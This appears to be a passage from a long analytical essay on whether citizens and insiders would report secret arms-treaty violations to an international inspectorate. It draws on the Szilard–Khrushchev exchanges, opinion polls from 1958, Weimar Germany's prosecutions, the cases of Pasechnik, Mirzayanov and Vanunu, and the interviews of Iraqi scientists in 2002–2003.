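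*Blueprint for the Peace Race* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1962), an outline treaty that the United States presented in Geneva on 18 April, proposed disarmament in three stages, the first two lasting three years each. Inspectors would watch states reduce their weapons at agreed locations and would monitor limits on production and testing at declared ones. They might search for hidden weapons zone by zone. Each country would divide its territory into zones, and inspectors would enter more of them as disarmament advanced, until they had inspected the whole territory.

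The summary of verification in the American outline includes inspection by zones, an idea Louis Sohn had developed, so at least part of his work had reached Washington. The summary does not mention reports from individuals. This omission was odd on practical grounds, since the two methods would have helped each other. Inspectors could have used a letter from the engineer to decide which zone to visit first.

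The Soviet draft of 15 March 1962 would have abolished armies, war ministries and general staffs, and its article on control begins with promises by states. David Wainhouse's 1968 survey of verification proposals is a useful check on both superpowers' drafts. Portnoy found no hint of reporting by citizens in the survey, and Wainhouse would probably have noticed if either superpower had proposed such a clause in Geneva.

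Finkelstein's account of how governments prepare for negotiations suggests why nobody did. A proposal's backers must first win over agencies and factions at home, including people who would prefer not to negotiate at all. They may have to show that the proposal would leave the country better off against its rivals. Few of these groups would have supported a reporting clause. Security officials would have lost some control over their own staff, diplomats would have had to deal with accusations from strangers, and the military was already hoping to learn about the enemy in other ways.

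### Khrushchev says yes

The strongest evidence that states have not simply refused comes from Nikita Khrushchev. In September 1960, while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly, a scientist asked him in a question-and-answer session whether he would agree to turn the whole population into an inspection force, with people in every country learning to detect disarmament violations and reporting them to an international agency. According to the New York Times, as quoted by Portnoy, Khrushchev solemnly accepted the idea on behalf of the Soviet government and added, "I am ready to undersign such a proposal at any time."

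Szilard met Khrushchev in New York on 5 October. According to *Conversation with K on October 5*, which Szilard wrote from his notes four days later, they talked for two hours about a seven-page memorandum Szilard had brought. Khrushchev wholeheartedly accepted an underlined passage in it. He said that if there was any doubt that they meant the same thing, Szilard could write out a statement right away and he would sign it. Szilard preferred to wait because he was afraid that writing the statement would use up the time he needed for other points.

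Szilard's notes do not include the wording of that passage, so it may or may not have been about citizens' reports. But according to his 1961 paper, the two men did discuss whether the Soviet Union would create conditions in which Americans could rely on Soviet citizens, especially scientists and engineers, to report violations. Szilard then had long private conversations on the subject in Moscow in December, and came away convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider it.

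Nothing came of Khrushchev's public promise, and there are good reasons to discount it. Within days of making it, he interrupted a UN speech by the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to shout that he would accept any controls if the West accepted his disarmament proposals. Their first stage would have eliminated every means of delivering nuclear weapons. Finkelstein quotes the Soviet explanation that control could be unrestricted after complete disarmament, because states would then have nothing to hide. If Khrushchev's promise about citizens carried the same condition, it did not bind him until the West agreed to disarm on his terms.

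Finkelstein thought Moscow had gained a great deal of propaganda value from such general promises, which tended to obscure its failure to agree on the details. A promise to let the people themselves inspect would have been especially attractive, since it made the Soviet government look more trusting than its critics.

Soviet policy at home also conflicted with Khrushchev's promise. Henry Cabot Lodge, who had accompanied him around the United States in 1959, described him in a report later published by the U.S. Department of State as ready to ease the jamming of American radio broadcasts but not to allow appeals to rebel against the government. Khrushchev might have seen an international body that asked Soviet scientists to report their own ministry as making a similar appeal. On 27 October 1960, about a month after his promise, the Russian republic adopted a criminal code that treated both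 flight abroad and passing secrets to a foreign state as treason, which courts could punish by death.

Still, Western governments could easily have tested the promise, though there is no sign that any did. Portnoy thought that making the proposal might be the only accurate way to gauge a government's response. An American president could have sent Khrushchev a one-page text and asked for the signature he had offered. Khrushchev would then have had to either refuse and lose his propaganda advantage or sign a commitment that later negotiators could hold him to.

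Mutual suspicion may have discouraged states from agreeing to such guarantees. Portnoy quotes a later example from William Rogers, the American secretary of state, who doubted in 1969 that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to stop testing missiles with several warheads. Rogers thought that if Washington proposed the ban too aggressively, the Soviet Union would suspect that the Americans had already finished their own tests. An American proposal that Soviet scientists write to an international body could have aroused similar suspicion, and the Soviet Union would have had more reason for it.

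Szilard and Khrushchev also discussed a direct telephone connection to the White House, which Khrushchev said he would install if the President wanted one. The two governments set up a teleprinter link in 1963, though more because of the Cuban missile crisis than because of Szilard. Still, the link shows that Khrushchev could mean what he said in that conversation, at least about a measure that revealed no secrets and gave his citizens no rights against the state.

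The exchanges of 1960 are therefore fairly good evidence that Moscow had not ruled the idea out, contrary to what many Western experts assumed. But they do little to show that a Soviet engineer could ever have used it. Even Szilard, who was more hopeful than most, was unsure whether one could.

### Satellites instead of citizens

Western intelligence agencies knew they could learn little about the Soviet Union by ordinary methods. In *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, the CIA director described it as a closed society that hid its missiles, bombers and submarines as far as physically possible. He was explaining to senators why his agency had sent U-2 spy planes over the country, but the same secrecy could have been an argument for asking Soviet citizens to help.

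Satellites soon did the same job with less risk. The United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite in August 1960, about a month before Khrushchev's promise. It also spent heavily on Project Vela, a programme to develop instruments that could detect nuclear tests. Finkelstein called Vela the largest single American research investment in arms control, with a budget of $60 million in one year.

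These tools suited governments for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. A government that owned a satellite could publish a picture, show it privately to an ally or keep it secret. It did not have to trust an international body or promise its own citizens anything in return for information. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* emphasises that states also kept the technology to themselves. Citizens' reports would have given every member of a treaty some of the same information, including the states that could not afford satellites.

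The change also weakened the governments' argument from sovereignty. Khrushchev (1960) told the General Assembly that the United States had treacherously invaded Soviet airspace and made such violations a deliberate policy. Twelve years later his successors signed a treaty on missile defences that forbids each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide weapons from them. Moscow had thus agreed not to silence or obstruct a source of information, which is much of what Szilard wanted for scientists. Governments can evidently come to accept an intrusion that they once called intolerable. But a satellite watches from outside the country, and accepting it does not encourage anyone inside to judge the government.

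By 1970 experts' standard classification of verification methods no longer included reports by a country's own citizens. The classification, which Portnoy quotes, divided verification into national methods, which need no access to another country's territory, and on-site inspection by foreigners. This helps explain why Wainhouse does not mention citizen reporting. He was surveying what negotiators had discussed, so his book is evidence that they ignored the idea, not that they had studied and rejected it.

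Governments could also tell themselves that they didn't need more inspection. Portnoy quotes a 1968 study by R. D. Burns of arms agreements made between the two world wars, which found that treaties with elaborate inspection had more known violations than treaties that relied on national honour. Burns concluded that what mattered was whether states had negotiated a treaty freely or had it forced on them. This is weak support for doing without reporters, because states ask for elaborate inspection when they already distrust each other, and inspectors find violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

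Official inspectors have also remained wary of information they do not control. The Princeton workshop report notes that independent analysts of satellite images meet resistance from the IAEA and from the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, although the IAEA uses public sources in its own work.

### Defectors by invitation

Governments still want people who know about hidden weapons, but have kept the right to choose which ones to admit. The 1949 law governing the CIA lets the United States admit up to 100 people a year, counting their immediate families, for permanent residence. They are exempt from ordinary immigration rules if the head of the agency and two other officials agree that their entry serves national security or intelligence. This provision resembles the asylum clauses of Clark and Sohn or the model convention, except that nobody can claim admission as a right.

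An intelligence service has good reasons to prefer case-by-case decisions on asylum to a treaty guarantee. It can question a defector before anyone else does and keep the answers from its rivals. It can turn away people who have nothing useful to offer, or whom it suspects of being double agents. It can also ask an informant to stay at work and keep learning secrets, whereas a person who uses a treaty right to leave can report only what she already knows.

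An insider who stays in place can be killed. From 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, passed documents about missiles to the United States and Britain, which promised him a new life in the West. He was still in Moscow when the Soviet authorities arrested him in October 1962, and they executed him the following year. His handlers had received about 18 months of extremely valuable information. Penkovsky was a spy and wasn't reporting treaty violations, but an insider who does so and relies on the goodwill of an intelligence service faces the same conflict between her safety and her usefulness.

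A treaty guarantee would not require governments to stop resettling defectors. They could keep their own places for defectors and offer separate ones to people who report violations to the inspectorate. A country that can resettle 100 people a year because of what they know about its enemies could probably take a few more who report treaty violations. Intelligence services would lose some sources to the open channel, and that may explain their governments' reluctance better than the burden of resettlement does.

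## Would people report?

Supporters of a treaty guarantee argue that the more people know about a violation, the more likely it is that at least one of them will report it. Suppose n people know about a violation and each independently has a probability p of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report in that year is then 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one person in a thousand would report a violation, the chance of at least one report is about 99 per cent when 5,000 people know about it and about 1 per cent when ten do. As a rule of thumb, the inspectorate has a 95 per cent chance of receiving a report once roughly 3/p people know, where p is the proportion who would report. That is 3,000 people if one in a thousand would report, and 300,000 if one in 100,000 would. The larger figure is more than twice the number of people who worked on the American atomic bomb project at its peak.

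So the argument is strong for large programmes but nearly useless for tiny ones. Melman asked three teams to devise ways of evading his inspectors, and one described weapons that as few as six men could operate. Melman replied that six men could not wage a military campaign without help from a wider population. He was right, but a government would not need to wage a campaign to blackmail its neighbours with a few hidden missiles.

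The formula also makes two doubtful assumptions: that p stays the same however many people know, and that one person's silence is independent of another's.

### Waiting for somebody else

Suppose the engineer at the enrichment plant has many colleagues who also know about the hidden hall. She wants the inspectors to find out, but she would much rather someone else took the risk, and her colleagues may feel the same way. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

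In his model, each of n people gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses c. If c is smaller than b, there is an equilibrium in which each person acts with the same probability. At that probability, each person is indifferent between acting and not acting, so the chance that none of the others acts is c/b. The chance that nobody acts is then (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody reports rises with the size of the group, because each person relies more on the others. If reporting harms a person half as much as a report would benefit them, a group of two stays silent 25 per cent of the time, a group of ten 46 per cent of the time, and a very large group almost 50 per cent of the time.

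Real insiders are less calculating than the model assumes, and they differ from one another. A few have a very strong conscience or little to lose, and a larger workforce is more likely to include one of them. But the model shows why protection may matter more than the number of insiders. If a guarantee reduced the expected harm from reporting to a tenth of the benefit, the chance that nobody in a large group reports would fall from 50 to 10 per cent. If the harm is prison or death, it may well exceed any benefit the engineer expects, and then the model predicts that nobody reports, whatever the size of the workforce.

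### Terror and solidarity

People may also keep quiet for a shared reason. Under a government that rules by terror, one public trial can frighten everyone who hears about it. Where people believe their country needs the weapons, insiders expect friends and neighbours to treat a report as a betrayal. In both cases, p falls for the whole workforce at once.

Suppose that one cheating government in three has this kind of hold on its people, so that only one insider in a million would report in a given year, while under the other two one in a thousand would. Outsiders can't tell which kind they are dealing with. A programme with 5,000 staff has about a 66 per cent chance of exposure within the year, and one with 50,000 has about a 68 per cent chance. Having ten times as many potential reporters makes hardly any difference, because nearly all of them stay silent under the first kind of government.

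Portnoy quotes Ithiel de Sola Pool, who compared inspection to fighting guerrillas. An army can't suppress even a small band of fighters if the population hides them, and Pool thought inspectors would do no better against a population united in deceiving them.

A government can also choose whom it tells. Portnoy quotes Bowen, who thought this would be difficult in research. Some scientists see themselves as members of a universal scientific community and follow their own rules, so a large secret project would probably include a few who might reveal it. The government could intimidate its scientists or recruit only fanatical patriots, but Bowen believed that fanatics were rarely the most creative scientists.

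The American bomb project counts against this theory. It employed some of the most creative and internationally minded scientists in the world, and very few left on grounds of conscience. Joseph Rotblat left in 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb, but he agreed not to tell his colleagues why. His silence shows that someone can refuse to take part in secret work and still keep the secret. It does not show what he would have done about a treaty violation, because no treaty banned the bomb and the United States was at war.

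### What people told pollsters

William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, tried to measure willingness directly. His paper in Melman's study describes a poll in six countries in March 1958, which George Gallup's American institute, its foreign affiliates and a Japanese newspaper carried out through personal interviews. They asked three main questions:

1. Would people favour a worldwide organisation that made sure, by regular inspections, that no nation made nuclear bombs or missiles?
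2. If it existed, would they favour making it each person's duty to report secret attempts to make them?
3. Would they themselves report "someone" in their country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons?

| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection (%) | Favour a duty to report (%) | Would report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 |
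| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 |

Melman thought that even if only half of those who said yes acted, they would be a massive source of support. In a large programme, the argument from numbers would hold even if far fewer did.

The samples have some obvious faults. In Japan, 43 per cent of the people interviewed were college graduates. The Indian sample came from electoral registers in five areas and included only 61 women. Evan was mainly concerned that the second and third questions were new and hypothetical, so people's answers might not be firm enough to predict what they would do.

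Evan had expected support to fall from the first question to the third because each question required more of the respondent, but in the United States it rose. Respondents' comments help explain why. Americans who opposed the inspection organisation often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those who promised to report a violation mostly talked about obeying the law. This second group seems to have imagined reporting a private criminal rather than their own Defense Department.

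Portnoy pointed out in 1971 that the third question asked about "someone", and it is unclear how many people thought this might include their own government or a person acting on its orders. A respondent could sincerely promise to turn in a private bomb-maker without ever considering reporting a ministry. The engineer is deciding whether to report her own government, so the figures probably overstate how many people would do the same.

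Evan tested his questions on two New York groups with very different outlooks, and the results give some support to this reading. The groups were 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had long campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, and 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation. In the scientists' group, 97 per cent supported inspection, compared with 53 per cent of the Legionnaires. For personally reporting a violation, the figures were 84 and 59 per cent.

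The groups differed in the direction Evan expected, so the questions measured something about people's attitude to international authority. But most Legionnaires said they would report to a world body, and fewer wanted the body to exist. Evan concluded that many respondents may have been thinking of peace in general, or of their legal duty, rather than of loyalty to something above the nation.

### Are scientists more willing?

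Scientists and engineers are the most useful potential reporters because they can recognise a violation. In the six countries combined, 84 per cent of them said they would report, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. Rotblat considered this difference significant and identified them as the key group for citizens' reporting.

The poll included only 51 scientists and engineers. With a random sample of that size, the 84 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The 15-point gap is therefore probably not just chance, but it could have little to do with their profession. Evan combined the six countries. In the United States, 80 per cent of all respondents said they would report. If most of the 51 were American or Japanese, their nationality would explain most of the gap.

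Evan found a more consistent link with fear of war. In all six countries, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report. This is encouraging for a treaty that people see as protecting them from disaster, but it also suggests that willingness could decline once the treaty has been in force for some years and the danger seems remote.

Johan Galtung's 1964 survey in Norway had a similar result. Portnoy reports, without giving percentages, that an overwhelming majority of Norwegians favoured inspection by the people and were willing to take part. Norway had no nuclear weapons, so few respondents would have expected to face the choice of whether to report.

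No comparable data existed for the Soviet Union. Portnoy saw no reason to think that Soviet citizens, particularly scientists, would be less willing than others to report. He pointed to a strong Soviet tradition of ordinary people helping to enforce the law, such as volunteer street patrols and "comrades' courts", in which workers judged one another's minor offences. But these institutions trained people to report their neighbours to the state, which is nearly the opposite of reporting the state to foreigners. In 1993 Rotblat suggested repeating the 1958 poll in the former Soviet countries and in countries that wanted nuclear weapons.

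### Palestine: an arms industry nobody gave away

At least two populations have lived with inspectors searching for hidden weapons. In Palestine under British rule, the Jewish underground army, the Haganah, ran a network of secret workshops, each with anywhere from a handful of workers to more than a hundred. The workshops made grenades, small automatic weapons and three-inch mortars, and the Haganah moved arms around the country by the truckload.

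The British army, police and civil service had far more power than any treaty would give an inspectorate. They searched vehicles, watched the ports and airports, and went from house to house under curfew. By Melman's account, they found no more than 1 per cent of the illegal arms that the underground made or imported. He talked to many former operators of the underground system and heard that its leaders knew of no proven British agent inside it.

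Melman does not explain how he arrived at the figure of 1 per cent, and people who deceived the British may exaggerate how well they did it. But the workshops certainly survived for many years, although several thousand people must have known something about them. If one in a thousand had been willing to talk each year, the British would probably have heard a great deal.

An international inspectorate would be in a somewhat different position from the British. The Haganah's supporters regarded the British as foreign rulers and the weapons as a defence against enemies close by, so a report would have helped an opponent disarm them. An inspectorate would act under a treaty that people's own government had signed, and would be disarming their rivals too. A cheating government would try to remove this difference by telling its people that the inspectors were spies and that the rivals were cheating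 as well.

### Weimar Germany: reports, trials and murders

Germany after the First World War is a better test, because some people did report. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned a German air force, and the army evaded both rules. *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service* (Bergien, 2008) finds that the illegal preparations for mobilisation had national and local backing, including from civil officials. Paul Levi, a Social Democrat who defended two of the journalists who wrote about secret rearmament, told the court in 1928 that nobody in his party's parliamentary group seriously opposed the rearmament.

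The journalists mostly belonged to small pacifist or communist groups outside this consensus. *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (Tscheu, 2026) describes how the authorities prosecuted them for "journalistic treason" under laws from the empire. In 1922, a Bavarian special court sentenced Felix Fechenbach to five years for passing information about paramilitary groups to foreign newspapers and a news agency. Walter Kreiser wrote in 1929 that the army was secretly developing an air force and working with the Soviet Red Army. Germany's supreme court sentenced him and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison.

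People disputed even then how many the courts punished. Critics spoke of more than 600 treason convictions in a year. The chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, replied that this was the number of pending cases, because his office had to open one whenever somebody complained, and that there were four convictions that year. Tscheu (2024), in *Publizistischer Landesverrat in der Weimarer Republik*, contrasts a count of proceedings made by Emil Gumbel, a statistician and pacifist, with that of another prosecutor, Paul Jorns. The supreme court handed down only eleven convictions of journalists over the whole period. Their sentences averaged 18 months in a fortress, the mildest form of imprisonment, and repeated amnesties let them out early.

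Tscheu notes that German courts treated journalists much more leniently than others convicted of treason. Leo Szilard remembered heavy sentences for Germans who informed the Allied control commission, but these were people who went to foreign officials. A person who told an international body privately therefore seems to have run a greater legal risk than one who told the newspapers. Official statistics for 1924 and 1925 record more than 500 convictions a year in a category that combined treason and the betrayal of military secrets with other political crimes, compared with about 20 a year before the war. These totals don't show how many of those convicted had reported violations.

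Informants also had to fear murder. Gumbel counted 354 political murders by the right and 22 by the left between January 1919 and June 1922, and found that 326 of the 354 had gone unpunished. Most victims were not informants, but secret right-wing groups did kill people they suspected of revealing hidden arms. In October 1920 Maria Sandmayr, a young servant in Munich, tried to report weapons she had seen at a former employer's country house. She seems to have gone by mistake to the printer named on an official poster about surrendering arms, and word reached the militia that was hiding the weapons. Her killers left a note calling her a traitor, and no court convicted anyone of the murder.

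People continued to write about secret rearmament despite all this. Berthold Jacob, one of the journalists whom Levi defended, said before his conviction that he and his supporters were unconcerned about possible proceedings. But many of those willing to speak had little inside knowledge. In 1925, after 80 soldiers drowned on an army ferry, Jacob wrote that a large share of the dead were illegal temporary volunteers. The supreme court found this false, and according to Tscheu the prosecutors' files suggest that he relied mainly on hearsay. The court wanted to protect the army, which makes its finding less reliable, but the mainstream republican press also thought his claims unfounded.

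The people who know most may have the lowest p, which is a problem for the argument from numbers. An army picks staff for secret work for their loyalty, and their careers depend on the programme. Pacifists were willing to report but mostly came across rumours and accidents.

Potential reporters may also doubt that anyone will act. Tscheu found that the Allied governments already knew about most of the illegal rearmament by the mid-1920s and tolerated some of it. The German foreign ministry worried more about French and British public opinion than about those governments. An officer who guessed that the Allies had decided to overlook a violation had little reason to risk prison by reporting it to them.

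The danger continued after the republic fell. After Hitler took power in 1933, the Nazis shot Fechenbach and sent Ossietzky to concentration camps, which ruined his health and led to his death in 1938. Jacob had fled abroad, but German agents kidnapped him from Switzerland in 1935, and the Swiss government had to press for his return. An engineer who trusts her present government not to punish her must also consider who might govern next and whether they could still find her name in the files.

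### Vladimir Pasechnik

Vladimir Pasechnik is the clearest modern case of an insider who revealed a treaty violation. He directed an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union. He defected to Britain in October 1989 during a business trip to France. He told British intelligence that the programme was far larger than Western governments had believed and that it included work on plague as a weapon.

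The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, banned all of this, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. The convention has no inspectorate that Pasechnik could have told. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's information secret at first and raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, who denied that there was an offensive programme. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where their hosts obstructed them. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Pasechnik settled in England, where he worked as a microbiologist and died in 2001.

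### Vil Mirzayanov

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons, and was responsible for hiding its work from foreign intelligence. His first article about this work, published in October 1991, attracted little notice, and he lost his job a few months later. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in a Moscow newspaper that the institute had developed a new and very powerful class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, while the government was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons.

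No treaty then in force prohibited the work. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their development, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature only in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Mirzayanov had exposed bad faith in a negotiation. Most of the reporting clauses described so far would not have protected him, because he had no violation to report.

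The Russian authorities arrested him in October 1992, held him for about 11 days, and tried him in closed court in 1994 for disclosing state secrets. Scientists and officials abroad protested, and the prosecutors dropped the case that March. He later moved to the United States. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not add these agents to its lists of specially controlled chemicals until 2019, the year after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England.

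### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. He took photographs inside the plant, left the country after losing his job, and gave his story to the *Sunday Times* in London. The newspaper published it on 5 October 1986, along with experts' estimate that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 nuclear weapons.

By then Israel was already holding him. An Israeli agent had persuaded him to travel from London to Rome, where others drugged him and put him on a ship. A court convicted him of treason and espionage after a closed trial, and he served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. The government has restricted his movements and his contact with foreigners since his release in 2004. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had revealed no violation of it.

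### What the three have in common

Of the three, only Pasechnik revealed a violation of a treaty in force, and only he escaped punishment. He escaped it because he was already abroad and took his information to a government that badly wanted it and was willing to keep him, not because of the treaty. Vanunu was also abroad, but he went to a newspaper, which could publish his story but not protect him. Mirzayanov stayed in Moscow and was lucky in his timing, because a few years earlier the Soviet state would probably have treated him much more harshly.

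All three spoke at an unusual moment, either on a foreign trip, after losing a job, or while a state was falling apart. This suggests that p is not a fixed trait of a person. An engineer may spend years willing to report but never have a chance to. A reporting channel in her own city would give her many more chances than Pasechnik had, if she could use it without the police noticing.

These men are known because they spoke, so their cases can't show how many others kept quiet. Biopreparat allows a very rough estimate, since it existed for about 15 years before Pasechnik left and had perhaps 30,000 staff at its peak. If it had that many staff throughout and he was the only one to report, the rate was one report per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a programme with 5,000 staff would have about a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year, compared with the 99 per cent that the formula gives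 if one person in a thousand would report.

The estimate probably understates people's willingness to report. Many of the staff did not know what their work was for, the workforce was smaller in the early years, and others may have talked to Western intelligence without this becoming public. If ten people had reported instead of one, the yearly chance for a programme of 5,000 would be about 11 per cent. Biopreparat's staff also had no inspectorate to write to and no promise of asylum, and they could rarely travel. But a treaty guarantee would have to raise the rate at which Soviet insiders came forward 45-fold to reach one in a thousand if ten had reported, and 450-fold if Pasechnik was the only one.

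## Can reporters be protected from a hostile government?

An engineer who wants to report a hidden enrichment hall has to get through four stages. She must reach the inspectorate, stay safe at home while it checks her account, leave the country with her family, and find another country that will let them stay. A promise of asylum does little for her if she can't get a passport. Even if each stage had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, her chance of getting through all four would be only about 41 per cent.

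The closest thing to a real test was in Iraq. On 8 November 2002, with the United States threatening war, UN Security Council *Resolution 1441* allowed inspectors to question anyone they wished, inside Iraq or abroad, and to help those people and their families travel. The IAEA used these powers to look for nuclear work, while UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

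### Making contact

Arms-control treaties do little to help inspectors speak privately with willing witnesses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every state has joined, gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site, but in the presence of officials from the inspected government, so staff can hardly accuse that government of a violation.

Human rights law offers reporters more protection. A non-binding UN declaration of 1998 recognises a right to communicate freely with international human rights bodies. A European agreement of 1996, which binds the states that joined it, lets people involved in cases at the European Court of Human Rights write to the Court freely and gives them immunity from prosecution for what they tell it. The immunity does not cover the same statements made anywhere else. An arms treaty could likewise grant immunity for statements made to its inspectorate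 but not for those made to a foreign embassy.

Resolution 1441 went well beyond the chemical weapons treaty. It required Iraq to name everyone who had worked on its weapons programmes, and it let the inspectors alone decide whether to keep Iraqi officials out of an interview. In the 1990s, officials known as minders had sat in on interviews.

The new right made no difference at first. UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews by 28 January 2003 and had held none, according to its joint statement with the IAEA (2003). The two people asked most recently had each insisted on bringing a witness. By 7 March UNMOVIC had asked 38 people and ten had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the final count as 14 private interviews out of 54 requested. The IAEA had somewhat more success. Squassoni (2003),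 in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, counts more than nine private interviews by the agency in February, mostly with scientists linked to uranium enrichment, but some interviewees kept a tape recorder running.

A minder or a tape could protect a scientist by proving that he had revealed nothing, which he could not prove after an hour alone with the inspectors. Blix (2003), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, wrote after the invasion that interviews had always been somewhat problematic, since people might be influenced by what "the brutal regime wanted them to say". Iraq had promised on 20 January to encourage people to accept private interviews. Most of the acceptances came in a rush as war approached, which suggests that the government influenced the decision more than the scientists did.

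UNMOVIC might have done better by requiring interviews with everyone on a list, as Lewis Bohn had suggested. Iraq gave the inspectors a list of about 500 weapons experts. Ten teams, each holding one interview every working day, could have questioned all of them in ten weeks, and the inspectors were in Iraq for 16 weeks. If every interview were private, an engineer could truthfully tell the police that she had been given no choice. A government could still order everyone on the list to refuse, but it would be hard to explain 500 refusals as personal preference.

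### Staying safe at home

Once the engineer has spoken, she depends on her government's promise not to punish her. The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2002, probably has the closest rule in force to Clark and Sohn's ban on punishment. It set up a subcommittee, now of 25 independent experts, who visit prisons, police cells and other places of detention and may talk to anyone there in private. Under the protocol, no official may order, permit or tolerate a sanction against any person or organisation for giving the subcommittee information, "whether true or false", or harm them for it in any other way.

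Like Clark and Sohn's clause, the torture protocol's clause covers organisations and penalties short of a trial. It also protects false reports, so nobody has to convince a hostile court that she was telling the truth. Rotblat wanted to consider punishing deliberate lies, but the protocol's drafters evidently thought a prisoner would be safer if the authorities could never raise the question of whether a report was true.

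More than 90 states have joined the protocol, including two with nuclear weapons, Britain and France. Both governments have therefore already promised not to punish people who tell international inspectors that a secret building on a military base holds a prisoner. The promise does not cover people who report a secret weapon.

A report about a detention cell may embarrass a government, but it rarely helps a rival's army. The subcommittee also keeps its findings confidential unless the government agrees to publish them or refuses to cooperate. An arms inspectorate has to tell other states whether the treaty is being broken, so it can't offer a government the same confidentiality.

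The subcommittee has few ways to enforce the ban. In October 2017 it suspended a visit to Rwanda because of obstruction and fear of reprisals against the people it had interviewed, and it later cancelled the visit. Leaving spared other detainees the same risk but did nothing for those who had already talked. Withdrawing would also be a poor response for an arms inspectorate, since a cheating government would want the inspectors to leave. Extra inspections after a reprisal, which Louis Sohn's scheme for a tribunal could have allowed, would suit arms control better.

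The Aarhus Convention of 1998 has a faster procedure. It gives people in almost 50 member countries, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, rights to environmental information and a say in decisions, and it forbids governments to penalise, persecute or harass them for using those rights. In 2021 the members created a rapid response mechanism, and in 2022 elected the French human rights expert Michel Forst to run it as special rapporteur. Anyone who has suffered a reprisal, or expects one, can complain to him directly. He can ask the government for immediate protection, approach it through diplomats or publicise the case, but he cannot order anyone's release.

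The convention's compliance committee found that Belarus had harassed opponents of a nuclear power station. In August 2021 a Belarusian court dissolved Ecohome, an environmental group that had helped bring the matter to the committee. That October the other members voted to suspend Belarus's rights under the convention unless it reversed the dissolution. Belarus did not, and it left the convention a year later. Szilard had relied on the right to withdraw to give governments a reason to reassure one another, but Belarus used it to get out of promises to its own citizens. A reporting clause should therefore continue to protect people for what they reported before their government withdrew, though a government that has withdrawn may not honour that either.

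National whistleblowing laws rarely provide the missing protection. The European Union's 2019 directive protects people who report many kinds of wrongdoing, but it does not change national rules on classified information. Human Rights Watch's *UN Report* (2015) describes a report by David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, who wanted the same protection for people in national security agencies and for those who expose wrongdoing at international organisations. He also urged states to punish retaliation. Human Rights Watch notes that American courts applying the Espionage Act cannot consider whether a disclosure served the public.

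International organisations can also fail to protect reporters. Kathryn Bolkovac, a police trainer working for a UN contractor in Bosnia, exposed sex trafficking that implicated UN police, and her employer fired her. She told Human Rights Watch that protective rules existed on paper but that putting them into practice was completely different.

The engineer is probably safest at home if her government never learns her name. An inspectorate has to work hard to keep it secret. In the 1990s, according to Squassoni, Iraq bugged the inspectors' hotels and offices and tried to place spies among them. An inspectorate that collects the names of people who accuse their governments can expect similar spying, so it should store as few names as possible.

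### Leaving with her family

Resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to help a scientist and his relatives leave Iraq for an interview. By the end of December 2002, Iraq had agreed to let its weapons scientists leave if they wished, but neither the IAEA nor UNMOVIC interviewed anyone abroad.

Part of the reason was practical, as the resolution did not oblige any country to receive the scientists or settle what would happen to them afterwards. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told CNN on 23 December that he would hold interviews abroad if he had assurances that the scientists could get political asylum or return safely. The IAEA listed other difficulties, such as getting relatives' consent and the exposure scientists would face simply by leaving. The Mail & Guardian reported that, according to British sources, Britain would almost certainly give asylum to any Iraqi scientist willing to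 provide information, but that there was a problem with neighbouring countries, including Turkey and Jordan.

Blix also objected on principle. The Bush administration had pressed UNMOVIC to court defectors aggressively, and some American officials wanted to remove experts from Iraq against their will. According to Nadis in *Spiriting away scientists*, Blix replied that his team would not abduct anyone and was "not serving as a defection agency". Blix doubted that interviews abroad would produce much, because even a scientist who brought ten relatives would leave others behind whom the government could hurt.

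He was right to refuse to take people by force. An inspectorate that did so would frighten the scientists it wanted to hear from and reinforce suspicions that it worked for a foreign intelligence service. His argument is weaker against voluntary departures. Some relatives will always stay behind, but a scientist may still prefer to have his wife and children out of the government's reach, and he can judge the risk better than an inspector can.

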